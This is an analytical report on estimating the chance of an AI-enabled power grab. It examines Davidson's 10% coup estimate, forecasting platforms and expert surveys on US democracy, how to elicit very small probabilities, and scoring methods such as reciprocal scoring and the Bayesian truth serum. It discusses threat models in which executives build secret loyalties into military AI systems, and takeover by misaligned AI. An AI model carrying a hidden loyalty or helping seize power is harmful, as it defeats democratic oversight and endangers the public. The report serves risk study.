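(20% × 2 + 5% × 3) / 8 = 6.9%

That minimum, like the 25%, holds only if progress is rapid.

### Davidson's 10%

When the AXRP interviewer asked how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was, Davidson said 10%, called the number "very made up" and gave no date. He gave his reasoning after the number, so it is more an explanation of the guess than the basis for it.

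Davidson thought some of the conditions for a coup were fairly likely: that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI, that little would restrain their chief executives, and that some executives would use AI to gain influence. As an example of the last, Davidson said Elon Musk had altered the chatbot Grok's instructions to promote political views Musk liked.

Other steps seemed less likely. An executive would have to do something as extreme as building a secret loyalty into an AI system before governments introduced checks that made this difficult. For the plan to work, the loyalty would also need to spread to many kinds of military equipment, and the executive would need to be confident that the AI wasn't secretly pursuing its own goals.

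Davidson suggested there might be two steps with a 40% chance each, which multiply to 16%. To bring this down to 10%, the conditions that Davidson considered fairly likely would need a combined probability of about 63%. Two conditions at 80% each would give 64%, but Davidson did not assign them numbers. The result is also sensitive to the two harder steps, which multiply to 9% if each has a 30% chance and 25% if each has a 50% chance.

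The steps mostly describe a plot by a company. While discussing them, Davidson noticed that a head of state could also seize power, and wondered whether to add the probabilities of the two routes, which would make the total higher than 10%. If each route had a 16% chance, the sum would be 32%, but the chance of at least one succeeding would be 29% if they were independent. They are probably not independent, because the first person to seize power would try to block everyone else, and a law requiring outside audits of military AI would hinder both routes.

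The two routes also involve different steps. A president could openly claim the right to command military AI, as Davidson explained earlier in the interview, so they would not need AI that was secretly loyal to them. The estimate would instead depend on whether a president wanted to rule without limits, whether Congress and the courts allowed the army to adopt systems that obeyed one person, and whether the public resisted.

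Davidson's reasoning is therefore compatible with any estimate from about 9% to about 30%. The 10% estimate is best read as a sign of how seriously a leading researcher on the subject takes the risk. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 2–20% adds little independent support, because the group drew heavily on the report Davidson wrote with Finnveden and Hadshar and received feedback from all three.

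### Forecasting platforms on US democracy

Platform forecasts about US democracy depend heavily on exactly which event is being forecast. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025) lists several forecasts as of October 8, 2025. Metaculus forecasters gave a 3% chance that Trump would stay in power beyond 2028, and a 25% chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030. On Manifold, where people bet play money, users gave a 48% chance that Trump's second term would be the end of democracy "as we know it".

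These answers can all be sincere, because a president can weaken the courts and still leave on time, and a successor can continue the process. The 3% answer is the closest to an estimate of a power grab, though it has nothing to do with AI. The 48% answer depends largely on how the question defines the end of democracy.

By March 5, 2026, the 25% forecast had fallen to 17%. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* cites this fall as evidence that platforms respond poorly to events, because Bright Line Watch's experts had lowered their rating of US democracy by 14 points on a 100-point scale. But that drop came between November 2024 and April 2025. Bright Line Watch reports that the rating rose from 54 in September 2025 to 57 in February–March 2026, so the Metaculus forecasters and the experts both became slightly more optimistic over roughly the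 same months.

The post's stronger argument is that traders have little reason to correct a long-term price. Someone who bets against an event priced at 5% puts up 95 cents to win 5. Even if the event is certain not to happen, the return over four years is only about 1.3% a year, less than many savings accounts pay. Unlikely events may therefore stay overpriced, which would make markets too pessimistic about democracy, the opposite of the post's conclusion. Commenters also pointed out that Metaculus forecasters don't tie up any money, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

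A change in wording can look like a change in opinion. The same post reports that Manifold's probability that the United States would still be a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term fell from 69% in October to 40% in March. A suggested change to the resolution criteria caused an 18-point drop in that market. (The October post gives 61% for the same starting date, so the size of the overall fall is uncertain.)

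Metaculus also publishes a U.S. Democracy Threat Index. According to *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025), the index is the average probability of 39 separate events, so it should not be read as the probability that democracy will end. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* reports that the index for 2027–2028 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and later settled at 39%. At 39%, forecasters expect about 15 of the 39 events to happen. The level of the index depends on which events are chosen, since adding ten very unlikely ones would lower it without making democracy any safer.

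Bright Line Watch's July 2026 survey shows how much the threshold matters even when the same people answer. Its political scientists gave an 8% chance that the United States in 2032 will have leaders voters can't remove, and a further 27% chance that it will have unfair elections and weak checks. A report could accurately quote them as giving an 8% chance of autocracy or a 35% chance that elections will no longer be free and fair.

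### Who gets onto the panel

In February 2026, the organizers of a small summit for leaders in existential risk surveyed the attendees, and later published the answers of the 59 who consented. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The organizers also asked when AI would be able to do most jobs and which risks deserved more resources, but not how likely an AI-enabled power grab was. The 25% can't be used as an estimate of that, because it includes extinction and takeovers by AI, and respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant.

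Of the 59 attendees, 43 wanted more or much more work on takeovers by humans using AI, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average response was +0.78, compared with −0.14 for work on takeovers by misaligned AI.

One critic objected that the organizers had chosen people who shared a particular set of views, then given them a reading list in which prominent members of the community argued for more work on human takeovers. In the critic's view, polling the group afterwards and presenting the result as the opinion of the field's leaders would amplify a view the organizers had helped spread. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

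The organizer accepted that the event selected for people concerned about existential risk, and that some had read the memos before answering. But the organizer thought the effect was real but smaller than the critic suggested, because attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, many attendees would have thought about the questions before the survey, and many had probably answered before reading much.

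Neither of them could show how large the effect was without a record of who had read what. Organizers of a panel on power grabs could avoid this problem by collecting initial estimates before sending out any reading. They should also ask about probability and priority separately, since several attendees favored more work on subjects they thought others had neglected.

Larger panels have selection problems too. Of the 826 experts whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. Bright Line Watch emails about 10,000 political scientists and usually gets 500 to 1,000 responses, according to *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*. The paper finds that the experts' ratings of US democracy follow those of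 Democrats among the public more closely than those of Republicans. This gives a skeptical reader a reason to discount the experts' ratings, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

LEAP's superforecasters offer some protection, because the institute chooses them for accuracy rather than interest in AI. But on the backsliding question, its published summary gives their view only for the unconditional version, and the 25% comes from the AI experts alone.

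### How resolution criteria decide the answer

EIU and V-Dem came to different conclusions about the United States in their ratings for 2025. Democracy Without Borders' *Democracy stabilizes globally after eight years of decline, EIU says* reports that the country's EIU score fell by 0.2 points to 7.65 out of 10. The country dropped six places to 34th but remained a "flawed democracy", as it had been since 2016. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) credits the courts with limiting the damage.

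Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) reports that V-Dem downgraded the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy, which still has free and fair elections. This is the first time in fifty years that V-Dem has not considered the country a liberal democracy. The country's liberal democracy score fell by 24% in a year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179, according to Particle News' *V-Dem 2026 Report Finds Unprecedented US Democratic Decline Under Trump* (2026).

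The two scales differ, so one can't directly compare a 24% fall with EIU's 2.5%. EIU's index also includes political participation and political culture, which can stay healthy while a president weakens Congress and the courts. The choice of index can determine whether a forecast proves right. In predictions for 2026 that Walsh introduced, Vox gave a 60% chance that V-Dem would downgrade the United States from a liberal to an electoral democracy. V-Dem did so in March, which gives a squared error of 0.16. If Vox had given the same 60% to a downgrade in EIU's next report, which did not downgrade the country, the error would have been 0.36.

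Most of the answers to the 60 questions behind EIU's index are experts' assessments, according to Surf Wiki, and V-Dem also relies on experts to rate countries. LEAP's forecasters are therefore partly predicting what other experts will think in 2040. If both groups share a bias, the forecast could be well calibrated and still misleading about the world.

EIU's categories also set a high bar. A country is authoritarian at 4 points or below and a hybrid regime from just above 4 up to 6. If the United States lost another 0.2 points every year, it would still score 4.65 in 2040 and would not count towards LEAP's total. A group of 56 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the Democracy Index of the United States in 2040?* (2020) expected a score of 7.06. Even sudden takeovers may move the index slowly. Guinea-Bissau had the largest fall of any country in 2025, after a military takeover, and lost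 0.66 points. The same loss would have left the United States a flawed democracy. (Guinea-Bissau started from a much lower score and had less to lose.)

A Manifold question about EIU's rating of the United States has a lower threshold, since it requires only one rating as a hybrid regime in a report published before 2030. But EIU publishes each year's ratings the following year, so only those for 2026, 2027 and 2028 are likely to appear in time. The score would have to fall by an average of 0.55 points a year, almost three times as fast as in 2025. A successful power grab in mid-2029 would probably come too late to count.

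Forecasters sometimes disagree because they interpret a question's criteria differently. Bright Line Watch compared the Metaculus community's forecasts for the Democracy Threat Index with those of three AI systems. The correlation between Metaculus and the median AI forecast was 0.88 for 2027–2028, when none of the events could yet have happened. It was only 0.30 for 2025–2026, largely because the forecasters disagreed about whether past events already met the criteria. Metaculus gave a 3% probability that at least one state would lose an existing law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while one of the AI systems gave 98%.

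Metaculus had to annul another question about whether regulators would approve a large merger after a payment to a group linked to the president. The criteria misdescribed the regulators' role and depended on information that wasn't public. Questions about secret loyalties or private control of military AI would be especially likely to depend on information that isn't public.

LEAP ran into a similar difficulty. In its ninth wave, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order did not count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had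 already released both models.

Forecasters who expected a restriction to come late had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a technology, not its release. They were right under the question's wording, even though a government had just cut off access to two of the most advanced models. The wording of a question about power grabs could also exclude a relevant event. If the question required a leader to stay in office after losing an election, a leader who used AI to cancel the election would not count.

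## Very small probabilities: how experts state them and what outcomes reveal

Someone who agrees with Davidson's 10% estimate for an AI-enabled coup in the United States must give it a much smaller chance in any one year, and for many countries the annual chance would be far below 1%. People have little practice with probabilities that small, so their answers depend heavily on how the analyst asks the question. Outcomes do little to correct their estimates, because the event will almost never occur, whichever estimate is right.

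### Percentages, odds and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked several hundred members of the public the extinction questions from its 2022 tournament. Their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then showed the same people a list of events with known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, the latter 600,000 times lower than before.

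Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses this result in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). In a follow-up, the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. A percentage scale can mislead in the other direction. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI but put the chance of extinction at "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

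The institute had changed both the format and the examples, so its survey can't show which change mattered. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) suggests that both did. In three experiments, people estimated unlikely hazards on different scales, including "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The choice of scale strongly affected the estimates, even when people could see the probabilities of other risks. Seeing those probabilities reduced the worst overestimates of rare events.

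Examples can also raise an estimate. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then raised her guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's guess, but researchers can run the same test on many people and many hazards because the true figures are known. The institute has begun a large experiment like this, led by Pavel Atanasov. By September 2024, it had answers from a few hundred people, and some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate estimates than others, though Karger did not yet know whether the difference would persist.

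At that point, the institute hadn't tried the two formats on experts or superforecasters, who may have firmer estimates. But even experienced forecasters can disagree widely. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the next month. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

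For a panel on power grabs, "x in 100,000" is probably a safer format than "1 in x". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) points out that people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may take the second for the bigger risk because 700 is the bigger number. The organizers could also ask each question in both formats, some time apart, and send any inconsistent answers back to the expert.

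Asking people about a tiny probability may change how they judge it. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the institute's plans, people usually treat such a probability as zero, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it.

### Round numbers, time spans and the size of the event

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) contains one of the best-known sets of expert estimates for an unprecedented attack. Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 specialists in nonproliferation and national security, and 85 replied. They included former defense secretaries, diplomats and weapons scientists. Lugar asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" within ten years. The 79 answers had a mean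 of 29.2% and a median of 20%.

The survey was a poll with no discussion, written reasons or calibration questions. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras objects that Lugar's report highlights the average even though the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. An academic paper from 2005, in a passage that Johns Hopkins APL (2024) reproduces, also misquotes the average, giving 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States.

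Scouras noticed an odd peak in the answers between 50% and 59%. On a question about "dirty bombs", which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, more than 30% of the respondents chose a number between 50% and 60%. Some of them may have meant that they had no idea, but nobody can tell without knowing their reasons. Scouras also collected individual analysts' estimates of the probability of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, and found that the intuitive ones tended to be either 1% or 50%. If people use 1% to mean "very unlikely", an analyst can't treat it as ten times 0.1%.

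Lugar asked about each kind of attack over both five and ten years, which allows a check on whether the experts took the length of time into account. The last column shows what the five-year median implies for ten years if the risk stays constant.

| Attack | Median, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Implied for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| Biological | 10% | 20% | 19% |
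| Chemical | 15% | 15% | 28% |
| Radiological (dirty bomb) | 25% | 40% | 44% |

Only the chemical estimates fail this check, though their average still rose from 20.1% to 30.5%. But the experts answered the two questions one after the other, which made it easy to give consistent answers. An analyst would learn more by asking each half of the panel about a different time span.

Estimates for events of different sizes look less consistent. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a sample of the US public said 10%. This survey was far more careful than Lugar's. It required experts to have relevant experience and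 provided background information with each question. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

The 2022 tournament asked about nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. Williams and colleagues convert its superforecasters' answers to an annual risk of 0.05% to 0.06%. The later survey's 1%, for a war that kills 10 million people, also works out at about 0.05% a year, although the smaller war should be considerably more likely. Experts gave about 0.11% a year for the larger event and 0.25% for the smaller one.

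The two studies had different participants, and the tournament began a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when fear of nuclear war may have been higher. Still, the comparison suggests that people may respond more to the general idea of a nuclear catastrophe than to the number of deaths. A panel on power grabs might likewise give similar probabilities for a power grab in one particular democracy and in at least one of 50. Its organizers could test this by randomly assigning each expert one of the two questions.

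### How little a non-event teaches

Suppose one expert gives a power grab in some country a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen. As with the forecasts of democratic breakdown, the outcome favors the lower estimate only slightly, because that estimate gave it a 99% chance and the higher one gave it 90%, a ratio of 1.1 to 1. A reader who had thought the two experts equally likely to be right should now give the second a 52% chance of being right.

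Independent non-events multiply. After n of them, the evidence favors the second expert by 1.1ⁿ to 1, which passes 20 to 1 at the 32nd. Smaller probabilities take longer to tell apart:

| Estimates compared | One non-event favors the lower by | Non-events needed for 20 to 1 | One event favors the higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 1.10 to 1 | 32 | 10 to 1 |
| 5% and 1% | 1.04 to 1 | 73 | 5 to 1 |
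| 1% and 0.1% | 1.01 to 1 | 332 | 10 to 1 |

The second row applies to the nuclear survey. If no nuclear catastrophe occurs by 2045, that outcome will favor the superforecasters' estimate over the experts' by 1.04 to 1.

An analyst who watches 32 countries for a year could collect 32 non-events, but those outcomes aren't independent if the countries are exposed to the same AI systems. The countries' armies may buy from the same few companies, and a secret loyalty built into one company's model would reach all its customers.

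The 10% expert might see a 20% chance that military AI everywhere has a flaw that plotters can exploit, with each country facing a 50% chance of a power grab if the flaw exists and no chance otherwise. The 1% expert might agree on everything except the chance of the flaw, which they put at 2%. If none of the 32 countries has a power grab, the first expert gave that outcome a probability of about 80% and the second about 98%. The evidence then favors the second expert by only 1.2 to 1, compared with 21 to 1 if the countries' risks were independent.

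Waiting for more years to pass has similar problems. The years before AI can replace soldiers and officials provide little evidence on whether a forecast about the period afterward is accurate. The first power grab would also change the odds of the next, since other governments would tighten their controls and other plotters would copy the method. Scouras argues similarly that analysts shouldn't describe nuclear risk as a number of attacks per decade, because the reaction to the first attack would affect the likelihood of a second.

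### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Brier scores, which average squared errors, barely distinguish between small probabilities. If an event's true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 5% can expect a score only (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016 worse than one who says 1%. Saying 54% when the true chance is 50% worsens the expected score by the same amount. Yet saying 5% instead of 1% overstates the risk fivefold, which could decide whether a safeguard seems worth its price.

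The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it rewards honest forecasts, and lower scores are better. The table shows how much worse each answer scores on average than an answer of 1% when the true chance is 1%.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
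| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

The columns use different units, so values can be compared only within a column. The Brier score penalizes a forecast of 5% about 20 times as heavily as one of 0.1%. The logarithmic score penalizes it less than twice as heavily, so understating a risk tenfold is a serious error too. The difference is clearest when the event happens. Forecasts of 1% and 0.01% then get Brier scores of 0.98 and 1.00, but logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 9.2.

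Rounding a very small probability down to zero barely changes a forecaster's Brier score, but under the logarithmic score a single zero permanently ruins the forecaster's record if the event happens. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that some participants in the 2022 tournament, most of them superforecasters, gave extinction a probability of exactly zero, and supposes that they meant "astronomically low". An analyst who plans to use the logarithmic score should therefore set a minimum answer, such as 1 in a million, and tell the panel in advance.

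The logarithmic score changes the penalty for errors, but it doesn't make outcomes more informative. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 1% probability, and another gives each 5%. The second gets the better logarithmic score if at least three events happen. If 1% is correct, there is still about an 8% chance of that. If 5% is correct, there is about a 12% chance that fewer than three events happen and the first forecaster scores better. No panel on power grabs will have 100 independent events to score.

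### Two decades after the Lugar survey

No nuclear attack occurred in the ten years that Lugar's question covered, which ruled out only the answers of the four respondents who had said 100%. The median five-year estimate was 10%, which implies a 90% chance of no attack, so the median respondent expected five years without one. Yet after four years without an attack, a blogger in Arms Control Wonk (2009) remarked that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid.

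David Albright, another of the analysts on Scouras's list, had put the probability of nuclear terrorism at less than 1% over ten years. The decade passed without a nuclear attack, which favors a 1% estimate over the survey's average of 29.2% by a likelihood ratio of 1.4 to 1.

It is also possible to work out how far the panel's average should have moved. Treat each of the 79 answers as equally likely to be the true risk per decade, then weight each by the probability it gave to a decade without an attack. With an average of m and a standard deviation of s, the new average is:

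m − s² / (1 − m) = 0.292 − 0.26² / 0.708 = 0.197

A reader who took the survey at face value in 2005 should therefore have lowered the estimate for the following decade from 29% to about 20%, if nothing else had changed. The drop is fairly large because the experts disagreed so much. If all had said 29%, the estimate would have stayed the same.

Higher estimates are easier to test. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin told a congressional hearing that the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year was 20%, or perhaps 10% (Arms Control Wonk, 2007). If the risk had stayed at 20% a year, the chance of no explosion in the next ten years would have been 11%. At 10% a year, it would have been 35%. No such explosion occurred in that decade, which is fairly strong evidence against a constant 20% risk but only weak evidence against 10%.

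A decade without an attack doesn't prove that the warnings were exaggerated, because people may have acted on them. Lugar had helped create a program to secure and destroy Soviet weapons, and almost four fifths of the respondents thought their own country spent too little on preventing proliferation. If such spending stopped an attack, the original estimate could still have been right about the risk without that spending. Similarly, if a parliament responded to a high estimate for power grabs by requiring audits of military AI, and the audits prevented a power grab, the estimate could have been right about the risk without audits.

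The most informative questions in Lugar's survey asked how many new states would acquire nuclear weapons. The median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within 20. Only North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006, has openly joined the nuclear powers since the survey. Of the 77 experts who answered the ten-year question, 69 said two or more, as did 60 of the 63 who answered the 20-year question. Nearly everyone overestimated proliferation, which is a better reason than the absence of a nuclear attack to suspect that their estimates of an attack were too high. It isn't proof, because most of them expected terrorists, not a government, to carry out any attack.

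Williams and colleagues asked experts to forecast whether certain events that might lead to a nuclear catastrophe would happen by 2030. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance and said it would roughly double the risk of catastrophe. An expert who starts at 5% would therefore move to 10% after an invasion and to about 3.3% without one, since 25% × 10% + 75% × 3.3% ≈ 5%. The outcome will determine which of these estimates the expert should adopt, but it won't show whether 5% was a reasonable initial estimate.

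## Checking a forecast without waiting for the outcome

If a panel puts the chance of an AI-enabled power grab by 2040 at 6%, nobody can score that forecast for years, and even then a single outcome will be little evidence of whether 6% was right. In the meantime, analysts can compare the forecast with other people's forecasts and with the same experts' answers to related questions. These comparisons work well for detecting careless, dishonest or contradictory answers, but much less well for showing that a probability is right.

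### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed it for questions whose answers will come too late or not at all, such as how many lives a policy would save. It has four steps:

1. The organizers recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
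2. The members of each team share evidence, and each submits a forecast.
3. The organizers calculate each team's median.
4. They pay each forecaster more the closer that person's forecast is to the other team's median, measured by the squared distance.

Suppose the members of one team put the chance of a power grab at 1%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 15%, and the other team's median is 5%. The members at 4% and 6% are one percentage point from that median and earn the most. The member at 15% is ten points from it, so their squared error is 100 times as large.

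According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the prize can encourage accuracy because, if all the teams expect the others to aim for it, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. But the teams could also earn the full prize by settling on any other number. Karger and colleagues illustrate this problem with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modeling. In each case, nobody could gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modeling, they must also do it to match her answer.

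This argument assumes that everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same answer. That is doubtful for power grabs, because participants in the 2022 tournament on existential risk debated for months and still disagreed widely.

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. They analyzed 1,284 people's forecasts of ten quantities, such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather, less than four weeks ahead. They randomly offered some people prizes for accuracy and others prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. They told the rest that nobody would score their forecasts. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the unscored group's average, so lower numbers are better.

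| Group | Error of the median forecast | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Unscored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, in the middle column, reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring people on outcomes. It did slightly worse on the other measure, but that measure is a poor guide because it adds up the squared distance between the true value and each of five percentiles. This favors people who put all five close together, even if their confidence isn't justified.

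A bigger limitation is that the superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes, so the other participants were predicting people who had a reason to care about the real price of oil. Two teams forecasting power grabs would be predicting only each other, and neither would have a prize tied to the real outcome.

The researchers' other study was closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The others said their reports had departed from their beliefs by only 15% on average.

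But the forecasters' median for total deaths in 2020, assuming no sudden change in policy, was 280,000, and the United States reported about 379,000. Someone who predicted 379,000 would almost certainly have earned less than someone who predicted 280,000. The main weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it can't expose an error both teams share, because it rewards people for predicting what others believe. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament shared a large error about AI progress, and two teams of them would have looked accurate when judged against each other.

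In that tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This doesn't necessarily favor the lower estimates, because most participants gave fairly low probabilities of extinction, and anyone who did the same and assumed that others thought alike would have predicted them well. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that researchers can identify talented forecasters by their similarity to their peers before any event resolves, but this can work only if the peers are roughly right.

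Forecasters also have an incentive to ignore private information. Karger and colleagues imagine a forecaster who finds a useful article in an obscure language and leaves it out of the forecast because the other team won't have seen it. They suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the most important evidence about a power grab might be known only to a few employees of an AI company. Larger teams wouldn't help much in that case, and an employee on the panel would earn more by ignoring the evidence.

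In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range forecasts and for judging which questions and explanations are most useful. They acknowledge that the gains may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Other methods check each person's honesty against other people's answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed one such method, peer prediction, for product reviews in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, but their example works equally well for auditors who inspect military AI systems for secret loyalties. Suppose that half of all systems are sound, and that inspections come out clean 85% of the time for sound systems and 45% of the time for compromised ones. Overall, 65% of inspections come out clean.

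An auditor who gets a worrying result should still think the next auditor has a 54% chance of a clean one. If the organizers simply paid auditors for agreeing, this auditor would expect to earn more by hiding the worrying result.

Under peer prediction, the auditor reports only the result, and the organizers do the calculations. They use the report to calculate the probability that another auditor will report a clean inspection, which is 54% after a worrying result and 71% after a clean one. They then score that probability against the other auditor's report. Reporting honestly gives the auditor a better expected score. With the logarithmic score, where lower is better, an auditor with a worrying result can expect 0.69 for reporting it and 0.75 for claiming that the inspection was clean.

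This requires the organizers to know how many systems are sound and how reliable the inspections are, and the auditors must accept the same figures. No one has such figures for secret loyalties. Each auditor must also expect the others to be honest. If all the auditors reported clean inspections regardless of what they found, each would score 0.34, which is higher than if they were all honest.

The Bayesian truth serum, which the behavioral scientist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the organizers to know these figures. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. The respondent's own answer then earns:

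ln(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Respondents earn further points for predicting the shares accurately.

Answers gain points when they are more common than people predicted. Suppose the organizers ask whether the chance of a power grab by 2040 is above 5%. The group predicts that 20% will say yes and 80% no, but 30% say yes and 70% no. Each yes scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and each no scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13.

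The method rewards honest answers because people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes will expect more yeses than someone who believes it is no, and will therefore expect yes to be more common than the group predicts. The proof assumes a large group whose members started with the same beliefs, differ only in the evidence they have seen since, and expect one another to be honest.

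*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize those items, and paying people according to their scores made their answers more truthful.

On a panel about power grabs, the method might discourage experts from playing down the risk to protect an employer or exaggerating it to raise money. But it can only reveal what they believe. In the example, the people who said yes would earn the same points whether a power grab was likely or almost impossible.

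### The misreported question in LEAP's first report

Predictions of other people's answers are also easy to misinterpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP report, published in November 2025, gave the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%.

The experts had answered a different question. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked them what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the discrepancy, and another critic then published a detailed analysis of it.

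The critic showed that the two questions can have very different answers. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks that 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% would choose it if it didn't. The expected share is then:

23% × 90% + 77% × 20% = 36%

LEAP scored this question by squared error, so the expert's best answer was 36%. Under absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, because the expert thinks a 20% share is more likely than the other possible share. The expert believes 23% about AI, but that is not the best answer under either rule.

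The critic doubted that many people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster who took part admitted answering as though the question asked for a probability. If some respondents did this and others didn't, the 23% average mixes answers to two different questions, and rewording the report can't separate them.

The institute corrected the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count a panel's votes. Karger added that the format separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from what that person thinks the others will conclude. The critic replied that the format doesn't reveal the panelist's own opinion at all. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress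 is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panelists will choose at random. Both sides agreed that the mistake didn't affect most of the report.

The critic proposed asking for the direct probability as well as the prediction that can be scored. The direct question is essential for power grabs. If a company executive took control of a government through secretly loyal AI and nobody found out, a later panel would say that no power grab had occurred. An expert who foresaw this would have to give a low probability that the panel would report a power grab.

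### Coherence checks

Some sets of forecasts can't all be right, whatever happens. Karger and colleagues excluded 72 of their 1,479 survey respondents for giving impossible answers to at least two questions, such as a 25th percentile above the 50th. The invented answers in this table contain less obvious mistakes.

| Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|
| The probability by a later date can't be lower | 4% by 2030, but 3% by 2040 |
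| Separate parts must add up to the whole | First power grab by a head of state 4%, by a military officer 2%, by anyone else 3%, but 6% overall |
| Steps that cover every route must multiply to the total | Capability 50%, attempt 20%, success 30%, but 10% overall |
| The overall probability must lie between the conditional ones | 3% if a law passes, 5% if it doesn't, but 6% overall |

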